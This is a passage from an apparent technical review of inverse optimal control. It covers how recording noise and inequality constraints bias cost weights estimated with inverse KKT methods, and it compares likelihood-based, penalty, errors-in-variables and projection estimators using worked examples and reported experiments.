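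To test the method on locally optimal demonstrations, Levine and Koltun simulated a point moving in a plane with one attractive region surrounded by four unattractive ones. They created the demonstrations by improving random sequences of steps until no small change helped. They judged each learned reward by the best paths under it from 32 new starting points. Their method converged to the correct behaviour as the number of demonstrations grew. The earlier maximum entropy method, which compares the demonstration with trajectories everywhere, did not, although part of its error came from dividing the plane into a grid.

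They also recorded people driving a simulated car in three styles and fitted a more flexible reward than a weighted sum. On new drives, the learned aggressive style averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the person. The learned tailgating style was less accurate, averaging 97.5 km/h instead of 115.3 km/h. These results suggest that the local approximation can work for human behaviour, but there was no true reward to compare the learned ones with.

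### What the likelihood costs

Compared with inverse KKT, the method needs second derivatives and more computation. If the cost is linear in the weights, the negative log-likelihood is still convex wherever H is positive definite. But it is not quadratic, so the solver has to work with a new H for every set of weights it tries, whereas inverse KKT compresses all the demonstrations into one small matrix at the start.

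More seriously, the method has no hard constraints. In the shelf example, inverse KKT assigns the hand's pressure on the shelf to a multiplier. The likelihood has no multipliers, so the pressure counts as a mistake by the demonstrator. For the hand at (1, 1), the likelihood is highest when w₁ : w₂ = 9 : 1, the same wrong ratio that inverse KKT gives when the observer overlooks the shelf.

An engineer can turn the shelf into a steep penalty, but must then choose or estimate its steepness, and a planner that minimises a smooth penalty lets the hand sink slightly into the shelf. These problems matter most for contacts. Englert and colleagues consider this method perhaps the closest to their own. They give the ability to handle constraints as a main advantage of inverse KKT, and their later comparison of the two methods includes a task with contact.

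The likelihood is degenerate when demonstrations are exactly optimal, which is the ideal case for inverse KKT. If some weights make the residual zero at a minimum with positive curvature, scaling them up together raises the likelihood without limit. The scale of the weights is then meaningless, though their ratios can still be meaningful.

Later methods keep the exponential model but replace the quadratic approximation with sampled trajectories. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) applied this approach to manipulation with real robots. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) applied it to autonomous driving, and also tried a version that reduces computation by replacing sampling with optimisation.

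All these methods assume a particular pattern of human error. In the exponential model, people deviate most where deviations add little to the cost, so a careful demonstrator may sway slowly but rarely trembles. But errors from a camera or joint sensor can be just as large in directions where the cost rises steeply as in directions where it is nearly flat. In a steep direction, even a tiny recording error looks like a high-cost choice by the demonstrator.

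## Why do small errors in a demonstration distort the weights?

A hand moves along a line with its resting place at 0 and a target at 4. The cost of stopping at x is x² + w(x − 4)², and the true weight is w = 1/3, so the hand stops at x = 1. A camera records many such movements, each with an independent error of mean zero and variance σ². An observer who knows the features x² and (x − 4)² wants to recover w.

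At a recorded position x̂, half the slope of the cost is x̂ + w(x̂ − 4). No single w makes this zero for all recordings, so inverse KKT minimises the sum of its squares. The solution is the sum of x̂(4 − x̂) over all recordings, divided by the sum of (4 − x̂)². As recordings accumulate, the average of x̂ approaches 1 and the average of x̂² approaches 1 + σ², so the estimate approaches:

w = (3 − σ²)/(9 + σ²).

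Without noise, the estimated weight is 1/3. With σ = 1 it is 0.2, and a robot that uses this weight stops at 0.67 instead of 1. More recordings don't help, because they only bring the estimate closer to 0.2. With σ = 0.1, the estimate is off by only 0.0015, because the bias grows roughly with the square of the noise.

### Noise in the gradients

To see where the bias comes from, write x̂ = 1 + e, where e is the recording error. Half the slope is then (1 − 3w) + (1 + w)e, and its average square is:

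(1 − 3w)² + (1 + w)²σ².

The first term is zero at the true weight. The second term shrinks as w falls, because the cost has curvature 2(1 + w) and the same recording error produces a smaller slope on a flatter cost. The least-squares estimate is a compromise between fitting the hand's behaviour and flattening the cost.

Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. Ordinary regression assumes that the explanatory variables are exact and that only the response contains noise, which then averages out. In inverse KKT, the explanatory variables are the gradients, which are noisy, and the response is the zero on the right-hand side of the stationarity condition, which is exact. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024) treat inverse KKT this way in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* and point out that plain least squares does not converge to the true weights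 as demonstrations accumulate.

Another experiment applied inverse KKT to a simulated car with six cost weights between 3 and 10. The car had a speed limit, but the noise affected only the steering, so it could not move the recorded speed off the limit. The root-mean-square error in the weights was about 3.2 whether the noise was 5%, 10% or 20% of the average input. Noise in the gradients can therefore cause large errors in the weights by itself, even at 5%.

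The compromise depends on the normalisation. In the hand example, the observer fixed the weight on x² at one. If the two weights must instead sum to one, all candidates have the same curvature, so no choice of weights can flatten the cost. The estimate then approaches the correct weights, (0.75, 0.25), at any noise level. Fixing the weight on the target at one causes the opposite error. With σ = 1, the weight on rest drops from 3 to 1, and the person seems to care equally about rest and the target.

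The sum rule removes the bias here only because both features have the same curvature. If the observer measures the distance to the target in units half as long, the curvature of that feature quadruples. With σ = 1, the estimate of w is then 0.24 when converted back to the old units.

For a whole trajectory with quadratic features and no active constraints, noise increases the expected squared residual by σ² times the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian. Under the sum rule, this shifts weight from strongly curved features to weakly curved ones. Squared acceleration is strongly curved because it rises steeply with any tremor. If a hand sways 10 cm to either side with a period of two seconds, and a camera records it 100 times a second with independent errors of 0.01 mm, the errors typically contribute about 860 times as much as the sway to the gradient of the squared-acceleration feature.

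Independent errors are the worst case for the acceleration feature. If a marker is 1 cm from its assumed location, every position shifts equally, which leaves the accelerations unchanged but distorts the distance to the target. Filtering the recording reduces rapid errors, but it also increases the smoothness that the acceleration feature is supposed to measure.

Englert and colleagues tested how much noise their method tolerates on the simulated seven-joint arm from their test of time-varying weights. They added Gaussian noise to optimal demonstrations, with standard deviations between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds at each noise level. The error in the weights grew steadily with the noise. They counted a run as successful if the hand came within 1 cm of the target. The task failed when the standard deviation exceeded 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the joint angles are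 in radians, an error of that size in one joint moves the hand of a metre-long arm by 0.02 mm. They conclude that inverse KKT requires optimal demonstrations.

If several recordings show the same motion, the observer can average them before computing the gradients. In the hand example, as the number of recordings grows, the average position approaches 1 and the estimate approaches 1/3. An observer who knows σ² can instead correct the sums by adding σ² per recording to the numerator and subtracting it from the denominator, which also gives 3/9, or 1/3.

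*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) applies a related idea to a much larger class of problems. It rewrites the forward problem as a convex problem over the distribution of states and actions, for which the KKT conditions guarantee optimality. It then estimates the distribution's moments, such as averages and averages of squares, from the noisy observations. The KKT conditions are therefore still useful with noisy data, provided one does not insert each recorded point as if it were exact.

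### A proof that more data need not help

Averaging and correcting both rely on errors in opposite directions cancelling out, but near a constraint they may not cancel. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) use this in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* to prove that the residual program of Keshavarz and colleagues is inconsistent, meaning that its estimate need not converge to the true parameters as data accumulate. The program penalises violations of complementary slackness instead of forbidding them. Statisticians usually regard consistency as a minimal requirement for an estimator.

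The proof is a counterexample in which a person chooses a quantity x between 0 and 10 to minimise x² − (w + s)x, where s is a known signal that is 0 or 20 with equal probability in each decision. The true value of w, which the observer doesn't know, is 10. Without the limits on x, the best choice would be (w + s)/2. When the signal is 0, the person chooses 5. When it is 20, the person would choose 15 but is limited to 10. Each recording is too high or too low by 1, with equal probability, so the observer sees 4, 6, 9 and 11 equally often.

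For the recording of 9, the slope of the cost is 18 − 20 − w = −(w + 2). A multiplier λ on the upper limit can offset this slope, but the recording lies 1 below the limit, so the violation of complementary slackness is also λ. The total penalty is (λ − w − 2)² + λ². It is smallest when λ is half of w + 2, and half of the squared slope remains. The same calculation for all four recordings gives these penalties for any w between 2 and 8:

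| Signal | Recorded choice | Remaining penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | (16/17)(8 − w)² |
| 0 | 6 | (36/37)(12 − w)² |
| 20 | 9 | ½(w + 2)² |
| 20 | 11 | ½(w − 2)² |

With unlimited data, the program minimises the sum of these four penalties, which is smallest at w = 6.59. An observer who uses this value predicts a choice of 3.3 instead of 5 when the signal is 0.

The bias comes from the recordings near the limit. At the true w, they account for 104 of a total penalty of 112, and only lowering w can reduce their part. The two recordings with signal 0 would by themselves give an estimate of exactly 10. Flattening the cost does not explain the bias, because the curvature of this cost is the same for every w. Aswani and colleagues similarly explain that the program measures how suboptimal the recorded decisions are, while noise acts on the decisions themselves, and that this difference matters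 most in problems with constraints.

Simulations show how much the constraints matter. In a linear problem, where the best choice is almost always at a limit, the residual program's average error was 0.87 with 10 observations and still 0.82 with 1,000, while a consistent method's error fell from 0.26 to 0.0009. The residual program is inconsistent, but its error isn't always large. In a quadratic problem whose solutions often lie between the limits, its error fell from 0.51 to 0.024, compared with 0.006 for the consistent method.

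Another test used real decisions, the temperatures that people had set on a thermostat in a Berkeley campus building. In the model, people balance saving energy against a preferred temperature that depends on the weather, and the setting must be between 70 and 76 °F. With 1,000 observations for fitting and 14,500 for testing, the residual program's predictions had a mean squared error of 2.22, compared with 1.31 for the consistent method, or typical errors of about 1.5 and 1.1 °F. The residual program's error was 2.24 after the first ten observations, so the additional data hardly improved it.

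The consistent method searches for parameters whose predicted decisions lie closest to the recorded ones. Aswani and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard in general, and the version they used in these tests is practical for at most four or five parameters.

Aswani found in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) that the residual program is still inconsistent when people really are only approximately optimal, even though it measures suboptimality. Noise makes their decisions look more suboptimal than they are. In the paper's counterexample, the true suboptimality is 1, but the estimate stays above 1 however much data the observer collects.

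### Constraints that noise switches off

Standard inverse KKT requires complementary slackness to hold exactly, so it is even more sensitive near a constraint than the residual program. In the example from the proof, neither 9 nor 11 is exactly at the limit, so the multiplier has to be zero for both, and the estimate falls from 6.59 to 5.

The same thing happens to the person whose hand rests on a shelf at (1, 1). If the recorded position is (1, 1.05), the shelf counts as inactive, λ is zero, and the residual becomes:

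r = (2w₁ − 6w₂, 2.1w₁ + 6.1w₂).

With weights that sum to one, its length is smallest at w = (0.905, 0.095) instead of (0.75, 0.25). The observer who overlooked the shelf made nearly the same error.

A better camera would not solve this problem. As the recorded height approaches 1 from above, the estimate of w₂ approaches 0.1, and it jumps to 0.25 only at exactly 1. Unlike the bias from noisy gradients, which shrinks with the noise, this error stays nearly the same size as long as there is any noise. Averaging many recordings doesn't help either, because the average height still differs slightly from the shelf's.

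A recording below the shelf causes the same error. A recorded height of 0.95 violates the constraint by 0.05. The product of λ and 0.05 can only be zero if λ is zero, so the estimate of w₂ is 0.105. Rickenbach and colleagues (2025) consider a simple correction called truncation, which treats a violated constraint as active. This gives the correct weights for the recording at 0.95. But the multiplier for a recording above the shelf is still set to zero, so with equal numbers of recordings at 0.95 and 1.05, the estimate of w₂ is only 0.16. In the example from the proof, truncation raises the estimate from 5 to 6, still far from 10.

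The squared penalty of Keshavarz and colleagues is much less sensitive to small errors and gives w₂ = 0.2495 for the recording at 1.05. It worked badly in the proof because the recordings missed the limit by a whole unit. Whether a miss is small depends on the units of the constraint, so the observer can reduce the penalty for a given miss by measuring the distance to the limit in larger units. In the proof's example, this raises the estimate to at most 9.7.

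### From constraints to penalties

Rickenbach and colleagues' main proposal is to turn the constraints into costs. An exact penalty replaces the constraint g(x) ≤ 0 with an added cost ρ · max(0, g(x)), which is zero when the constraint holds and rises in proportion to the violation when it doesn't. If ρ is at least as large as the constraint's multiplier, the solution of the original forward problem also solves the new one. The shelf's multiplier is 3, so a cost of at least 3 per unit of depth below the shelf keeps the hand at height 1.

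In the inverse problem, ρ is one more unknown weight, and the residual is still linear in all the unknowns. The slope of max(0, g) is undefined at a point exactly on the constraint, so the researchers use the slope on the forbidden side. They prove that this formulation gives the same cost weights as standard inverse KKT when the data are exact.

With noisy data, the slope of the penalty still switches abruptly between zero and its full value at the constraint. The researchers therefore replace the penalty with its average over the noise. If the recorded value of g has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_g, the average of max(0, g) is:

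σ_g p(μ/σ_g) + μ P(μ/σ_g),

where p is the density of the standard normal distribution and P is its cumulative distribution function. The slope of this curve with respect to μ is P(μ/σ_g). It is one half at the constraint, 0.16 at one standard deviation inside the permitted region and 0.02 at two. The researchers estimate μ from the average of the demonstrations. The width σ_g follows from the size of the noise in the direction of the constraint, so nobody has to choose it.

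Suppose ten recordings of the hand have an average position of (1, 1.02) and the standard deviation of the height is 0.05. The slope of the smoothed penalty is then 0.34 instead of zero. The gradients at the average position have vertical components 2.04 and 6.04, so the correct weights leave an upward slope of 0.75 × 2.04 + 0.25 × 6.04 = 3.04. A penalty weight of about 8.8 cancels this slope, so the residual is zero at w = (0.75, 0.25). The value of ρ no longer equals the multiplier, but the observer only needs the cost weights.

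Smoothing makes the penalty's slope nonzero everywhere, so even a distant constraint could explain part of the motion if its ρ were large enough, and the problem would have too many solutions. The researchers therefore set the smoothed penalty to zero wherever its value is at most 0.005. Unlike the width, this threshold is a choice. At the constraint itself, the smoothed penalty is 0.4σ_g, so if σ_g is below about 0.0125, the rule would discard even a constraint that the average motion meets exactly. In the tests with almost no noise, the researchers lowered the threshold to zero.

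The derivation assumes linear constraint functions and Gaussian noise. The method estimates one set of penalty weights for all demonstrations, whereas standard inverse KKT gives each demonstration its own multipliers. Sharing the weights reduces the number of unknowns, but it suits repeated recordings of one motion better than demonstrations from different starting points.

Rickenbach and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems: a mass on a spring with a damper, an inverted pendulum and the kinematic bicycle, a simple model of a car. Each motion lasted ten steps of 0.1 seconds and had an upper limit on one input. They added noise to the inputs in proportion to the inputs' average size. They used ten demonstrations for every estimate and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average root-mean-square error in the weights, whose true values lie between 3 and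 10.

| System | Noise | Standard inverse KKT | Truncation | Smoothed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Spring and damper | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Bicycle | 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Bicycle | 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

On the spring and damper, truncation did slightly better than the smoothed penalty, but by less than the spread between repetitions. On the pendulum, truncation hardly helped. On the bicycle at 10% noise, truncation's results had a standard deviation of 173, compared with 0.54 for the smoothed penalty.

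Doubling the noise made little difference to standard inverse KKT on the first two systems, as expected if the error comes from switching off the limit. On the pendulum, the error was 8.60 in every repetition. The true weights are 10, 5 and 7, and √(5² + 7²) ≈ 8.60, so the method probably kept the first weight at its true value and set the other two to zero.

With 0.01% noise, all three methods had errors of at most 0.01. Strict complementary slackness should have failed even at this noise level, so the software presumably counted a constraint as active if the recording came very close to it. Such a tolerance protects against tiny errors but not larger ones.

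The size of the 372.84 error on the bicycle depends on how the weights are scaled. The true weights add up to 39, and non-negative estimates with the same sum could be at most about 40 from the truth. The standard estimate is useless either way, but the ratio of almost 1,500 between the errors of 372.84 and 0.25 exaggerates the improvement.

Besides treating the constraints differently, the compared methods also combine the demonstrations differently. Standard inverse KKT and truncation square each demonstration's residual and add up the squares, while the penalty method averages the gradients over the demonstrations and then squares the result. In the example of the hand between rest and target, this averaging alone changes the estimate from 0.2 to the correct 1/3. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how much of the gain comes from the smoothed penalty. It would have been useful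 to also test standard inverse KKT with averaged gradients.

In another test on the bicycle, the researchers gave the estimator a car length that was wrong by up to 5%. At 5% noise, the smoothed penalty had an error of 0.61, compared with 9.73 for truncation and 370.99 for the standard method. At 0.01% noise, the error was 0.45 for the smoothed penalty and 2.74 for both truncation and the standard method. A small error in the model can therefore distort the standard estimate even when the recording is almost perfect.

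### Is the basic method usable?

Bečanović and colleagues conclude that nobody should use inverse KKT in its current formulation. They write that even a very small amount of noise can produce completely different weights, and that noise is inherent in human motion. They cite planar-arm simulations by Colombel and colleagues, in which joint-angle errors of 0.1° led to large errors in both the weights and the motion. An error of 0.1° is almost 90 times the noise level at which Englert and colleagues' reaching task began to fail, if their angles are in radians.

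Bečanović and colleagues say their conclusion is clear in the research community. They cite four experimental studies for it, all from either Colombel's group or their own, but the inconsistency proofs support it independently.

Rickenbach and colleagues agree that the least-squares estimate is generally biased, but they consider it a good approximation when the noise is small enough, and they base their penalty method on least squares. As evidence, they cite results by Menner and colleagues and by Keshavarz and colleagues. The consumer example from Keshavarz and colleagues is weak support because its data contained no noise.

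In an earlier paper from the same institute, *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, Menner and Zeilinger (2020) compared a convex relaxation of the KKT conditions with two methods that combine the conditions with a statistical noise model. They found the convex method computationally efficient but less robust to noise than the other two.

*3DIOC* (Qu, He and Duan, 2024) develops a KKT-based method and a bilevel method for linear systems with quadratic costs, and chooses between them based on the data. Neither method needs a model of the system. When the data are exact and sufficient to identify the cost, both recover the true cost up to scale, and the KKT-based method takes less computation. With noisy data, the paper found the KKT-based method's performance unpromising and turned to the bilevel method, whose predictions approach the best possible accuracy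 as data accumulate. The forward problem has no inequality constraints, so the poor performance cannot be due to noise making an active constraint look inactive. This is further evidence that careful treatment of constraints is not enough to make the basic method robust.

The two sides disagree mainly about which noise levels matter in practice. None of these researchers objects to using inverse KKT on exact solutions from a motion planner. For recorded human motion, the evidence supports Bečanović and colleagues, including the Zurich group's own experiments, in which the standard method failed on all three systems at 5% noise. What counts as a small error also varies from case to case. An error of a tenth of a unit was harmless for the hand between rest and target, but a hundredth of a millimetre can swamp the gradient of a squared-acceleration feature.

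An observer can test a recording by adding artificial errors as large as the sensor's and estimating the weights again, which takes little computation. If the weights change a lot, the sensor's own errors have probably distorted the original estimate just as much. Stable weights are weaker evidence that the original estimate is accurate, because a constraint that the original noise made inactive will usually stay inactive in the new estimates.

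## Can the weights and the intended trajectory be estimated together?

Inverse KKT evaluates the KKT conditions at the recording, so every recording error changes the gradients from which it computes the weights. But a demonstrator can have followed an optimal trajectory even if the recording of it violates the conditions. Several methods therefore treat the optimal trajectory x as another unknown. They require x to satisfy the conditions exactly, and they choose x and the weights together so that x is as close as possible to the recording x̂:

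minimise Σ_d ‖x̂⁽ᵈ⁾ − x⁽ᵈ⁾‖² over w and all x⁽ᵈ⁾, λ⁽ᵈ⁾ and ν⁽ᵈ⁾,

subject to the following conditions for each demonstration d:

- G(x)w + A(x)λ + B(x)ν = 0
- g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0
- λ ≥ 0 and λⱼgⱼ(x) = 0 for every j.

The gradients in G, A and B are now evaluated at the unknown trajectory x. Inverse KKT can drop the feasibility condition, but here it restricts the solution, because x must satisfy the constraints even where the demonstration x̂ violates them.

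In the hand example, the resting place is at 0, the target is at 4, and the true weight on the target is w = 1/3. The intended stopping point x satisfies x + w(x − 4) = 0. For each x from 0 up to but not including 4, some w satisfies this condition, so the x that best fits the recordings is their average. As recordings accumulate, the average approaches 1 and the estimate w = x/(4 − x) approaches 1/3. With a noise variance of one, the inverse KKT estimate approached 0.2.

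The method measures errors as distances instead of slopes, so a steep cost no longer magnifies them. The normalisation also no longer matters, because rescaling the weights doesn't change which trajectories are optimal. But the method needs more data than it takes to fit the unknowns exactly. With a single recording of the hand, x equals x̂ and the estimate is the same as with inverse KKT. The method improves on inverse KKT when there are repeated recordings, or a long trajectory governed by only a few weights.

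The same approach also solves the example that Aswani and colleagues used to prove the residual program inconsistent. When the signal is 20, the best choice is the upper limit of 10 for any non-negative w, so the recordings of 9 and 11 do not affect the estimate of w. When the signal is 0, the best choice is w/2. The recordings of 4 and 6 average 5, which gives the true value, w = 10.

### What the additional unknowns cost

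The joint problem is not convex, because the weights multiply gradients that depend on x. In the hand example, (x, w) = (0, 0) and (2, 1) both satisfy the condition, but their midpoint, (1, 0.5), does not.

A solver can therefore stop at a poor local minimum. If a demonstrator moves an arm around the right side of a pillar and the search starts from a planned trajectory that passes it on the left, small changes can't move the plan to the right without going through the pillar. The search may then adjust the weights to fit the wrong route. Starting the planner from the recording reduces this risk. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) lists local minima as a weakness of bilevel methods in high-dimensional problems.

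Inequality constraints also make joint estimation harder. In complementary slackness, λⱼ and gⱼ(x) are now both unknown, so the solver must determine which constraints are active at each time step. An input with an upper and a lower limit can be at either limit or between them, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations over ten steps.

Standard nonlinear solvers struggle with this complementarity condition because it violates the usual regularity condition everywhere. The gradient of the product λⱼgⱼ is parallel to the gradient of gⱼ if the constraint is active with a positive multiplier, and to the gradient of λⱼ if the constraint is inactive. In both cases, the two gradients are linearly dependent. Rickenbach and colleagues (2025) mention this difficulty when they introduce their penalty method, which avoids it.

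### From two loops to one

The oldest version is the bilevel method, in which an outer loop searches over weights and an inner loop plans a motion for each candidate. Mombaur and colleagues popularised it in 2010 with a study of the paths people choose when walking to a given place. The planner handles the inequality constraints, so the observer never has to choose which ones are active. A good planner also returns minima rather than maxima or saddle points.

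The alternative is to replace the inner problem with its KKT conditions, which turns the two loops into the single problem above. Albrecht and colleagues did this in 2011 in their work on human reaching. A 2012 companion paper, *A bilevel optimization approach to obtain optimal cost functions for human arm movements*, studies which mixture of cost functions from the literature best reproduces recorded arm movements, using a nonlinear model of the arm's dynamics. In the single-level form, the solver changes the weights and the trajectory at the same time, and the trajectory only has to be optimal when the solver finishes.

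In simulations by Bečanović and colleagues, the single-level method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for a bilevel method with a derivative-free outer search. They simulated a two-joint arm with one-metre links moving from hanging down to a point in front of the body in 1.2 seconds. The trajectory had 120 samples, and the cost combined joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque. They added Gaussian noise of between 0.1° and 10° to the joint angles, with a different level for each joint, and started each search from random weights.

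The error in the recovered trajectory grew only in proportion to the noise, and large errors in the weights were rare. At some noise levels, however, the method recovered the right trajectory with the wrong weights. The researchers attribute this to features that behave alike, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Changing the weights of these features hardly changes the optimal motion, so the search can adjust them to fit the noise slightly better. Estimating the weights and trajectory together doesn't make the weights identifiable if the demonstration barely constrains them. Each estimate here came from a single recording, and the researchers recommend using several.

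Their forward problem has no inequality constraints, which removes the hardest part of the joint problem. To compare their method with inverse KKT, they rely on earlier simulations by Colombel and colleagues rather than running inverse KKT on the same data.

### Deciding which constraints were active

Menner and Zeilinger's *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* handles the inequality constraints. It assumes that the recorded inputs are normally distributed around the optimal ones and finds the weights that make the recording most likely. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, these weights minimise the distance between the recorded and optimal inputs. One version of the method takes the recorded starting state as exact, and another estimates it along with the weights.

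To avoid trying every combination of active constraints, they use a branch-and-bound search, which discards combinations that cannot win:

1. They estimate the weights on the assumption that no constraint is active, and note the likelihood.
2. For each constraint, they find the most likely trajectory on which it is active, without requiring that trajectory to be optimal. This likelihood is an upper limit on what any estimate with this constraint active can reach. If it is no higher than the value from the first step, they discard the constraint.
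3. They compute the same kind of upper limit for each combination of the remaining constraints and sort the combinations by it.
4. They solve the full problem for one combination after another, starting with the highest limit, and stop when the next limit is no higher than the best likelihood found so far.

Suppose a hand has its resting place at (0, 0) and its target at (4, −2), and a shelf stands at height −0.6. The hand's recorded stopping position is (1, −0.52). Without the shelf, the optimal stopping points are on the line from the resting place to the target, and the nearest one is 0.018 from the recorded position. Every point on the shelf is at least 0.08 away, so the search discards the shelf without estimating any weights for it.

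If the shelf is at height 1 and the recorded position is (1, 1.05), the first step finds no solution, because every point on that line is below the shelf. With the shelf active, the closest optimal point is (1, 1), which gives the correct weights (0.75, 0.25). Inverse KKT treated the shelf as inactive here and found weights of (0.905, 0.095).

For linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints, Menner and Zeilinger prove that the expected log-likelihood is highest at the true weights if the method also estimates the starting state. Without that estimate, the result holds only when the recorded starting state is exact. They also prove that the least-squares version of inverse KKT lacks this property.

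Their simulations used a linear and a nonlinear system, each with two state components and one input limited to between −1 and 1, over ten steps. They repeated each combination of noise levels 1,000 times and compared the inputs that the estimated weights produce with the true optimal ones. All three methods were exact without noise. As the noise grew, the error rose fastest for inverse KKT and slowest for the method that estimates the starting state, even when the recorded starting state was almost exact.

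On the linear system, the median computing time was 0.15 seconds for inverse KKT, 1.19 seconds for maximum likelihood and 3.07 seconds when the starting state was also unknown. However, ten inputs are few, and the number of combinations can still grow exponentially if many constraints are plausibly active in a longer motion.

### Errors-in-variables estimators

Menner and Zeilinger's method requires the user to specify the size of the noise. Rickenbach and colleagues (2024) estimate it from the data, assuming that all demonstrations are noisy versions of one optimal input sequence. They propose two estimators.

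The first method is Bayesian and assumes a known form for the noise distribution, such as Gaussian. It minimises the distance to the recordings plus a penalty on the stationarity residual, so the estimated trajectory only has to be nearly stationary. Prior distributions add further terms to this objective. Before minimising it, the researchers sample from the distribution of the unknowns given the data, which provides the noise covariance and a good starting point.

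The second estimator is a form of total least squares, which corrects the explanatory variables of a regression as well as its response. It enforces stationarity exactly and assumes only that the noise has zero mean. It alternates between estimating the noise covariance from the current trajectory and solving for a new trajectory and new weights.

The researchers tested the estimators on a mass with a spring and damper, a kinematic bicycle, and a model of how insulin controls blood glucose. Each system had one inequality constraint on an input. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the weights, averaged over ten repetitions.

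| System | Noise | Inverse KKT | Bayesian estimator | Total least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | 5% | 2.78 | 0.16 | not tested |
| Spring and damper | 20% | 2.08 | 0.55 | not tested |
| Bicycle | 5% | 3.20 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Bicycle | 20% | 3.18 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Glucose | 5% | 0.12 | not tested | 0.09 |
| Glucose | 20% | 0.24 | not tested | 0.12 |

The gain was large for the first two systems and small for glucose at 5% noise. But even there, the method's estimate of the intended insulin doses had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.70 for the average of the demonstrations.

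Runs averaged 61.3 seconds for the spring and damper and between 52 and 110 seconds for the other systems, although no motion had more than 20 steps. The solver starts with a relaxed version of complementary slackness and tightens it gradually. The researchers had to tune this process separately for each experiment, and they call the tuning delicate.

When the covariance is fixed, the shared intended trajectory affects the squared distance to the demonstrations only through its distance from their average. For the spring and damper at 5% noise, that average was within 0.005 of the optimal inputs, so an inverse KKT estimate from it might have had a much lower error than the 2.78 in the table. The researchers suggest this estimate as a starting point for their own methods but don't report its error.

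Both estimators are consistent if the dynamics and constraints are linear, the features are quadratic, the noise has zero mean, and the solver finds the global minimum. A suitable global algorithm exists for this class of problems, but the experiments used a local solver. The proof shows that the true trajectory and weights minimise the objective when data are unlimited. Any other weights that make the same trajectory optimal also minimise the objective, so the weights must also be identifiable.

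### Projecting onto the optimal trajectories

Geometrically, all these methods look for the point nearest to the recording in the set of trajectories that are optimal for some weights. Colombel (2023), in *Projected Inverse Optimal Control*, presents a method, developed with Daney and Charpillet, that searches this set without using the weights at all. Put the gradients of all features and constraints side by side in a matrix J(x). Stationarity means that some non-zero combination of its columns is zero, which is the case exactly when the determinant of JᵀJ is zero. The method therefore solves:

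minimise ‖x̂ − x‖² over x, subject to det(J(x)ᵀJ(x)) = 0.

It then computes the weights by applying inverse KKT to the projected trajectory, where the residual is zero.

When the hand's resting place is (0, 0), its target is (4, −2) and there is no shelf, the determinant is 64(x₁ + 2x₂)², which is zero on the line through the two points. A recording at (1.2, −0.1) projects onto (1, −0.5), which gives the weights (0.75, 0.25). But the line continues beyond both points, and the determinant condition does not restrict the signs of the weights. A recording near (−1, 0.5) therefore projects onto a part of the line where the weight on the target is negative.

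The example also shows why the method fails with ordinary gradient-based solvers. The determinant is a square, so it is never negative and its gradient, 128(x₁ + 2x₂)(1, 2), is zero everywhere on the line. Dahmani and colleagues point out that this happens in general and violates the regularity condition that such solvers need. The equations for the solver's next step become singular at the solution. The determinant is also slow to compute for long trajectories, so Colombel and colleagues described each motion by a polynomial with few parameters. According to Bečanović and colleagues, the polynomial description limits which movements the method can represent and rules out the usual efficient solvers. The original version of the method also did not handle constraints in the forward problem.

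Dahmani and colleagues also treat the set of optimal trajectories geometrically, but describe it as a smooth surface, or manifold. With n features and weights that sum to one, n − 1 of the weights are free. Under suitable conditions, each choice of these weights corresponds to one optimal trajectory, so the manifold has n − 1 dimensions. The search moves along this manifold, and a planner computes the trajectory for each new set of weights, so every candidate is optimal.

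To choose a direction, the method needs to know how the optimal trajectory changes with the weights. Differentiating the KKT conditions gives a linear system for this. With equality constraints only, a small change dw in the weights changes the trajectory and multipliers by dx and dν, where:

H dx + B dν = −G dw

Bᵀ dx = 0

H is again the Hessian of the Lagrangian. For the hand between 0 and 4, dx/dw = 2.25 at w = 1/3, so raising w by 0.01 moves the stopping point by about 0.02.

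This method minimises the same quantity as the bilevel method and still plans a motion for each candidate, but it also uses the derivative, so it needs fewer candidates than a search without one. On recorded human arm movements, it was at least as accurate as the bilevel method and took about a quarter of the time. It requires features and constraints with continuous second derivatives, linearly independent constraint gradients, and a matrix J whose rank is at most one short of full, so that each trajectory determines its weights.

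### A convex method for noisy data

None of these methods guarantees a global minimum for a general nonlinear system. Wang, Ringh and Zhang provide this guarantee for one class of problems in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*. In these problems, the demonstrator minimises the expected sum of all future costs, and a cost t steps ahead counts αᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some α between 0 and 1. This suits a task that continues indefinitely, such as a thermostat controlling temperature, better than a single movement, such as reaching for a cup.

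They describe behaviour by its occupation measure, which records how often the demonstrator visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting less. The total cost is linear in this measure because it multiplies the cost of each combination by its discounted visits and adds up the results. The dynamics are also linear in the measure, because the visits to a state are the initial ones plus the discounted arrivals from other states. A nonlinear control problem therefore becomes a linear program with infinitely many unknowns. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, had already used occupation measures for the inverse problem.

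A linear program is convex, so its KKT conditions are sufficient for a global optimum. The multipliers of the dynamics form a function V, which gives a value to each state. Write ℓ(x, a) for the cost of taking action a in state x, and define:

ψ(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) + α · (expected V of the next state) − V(x).

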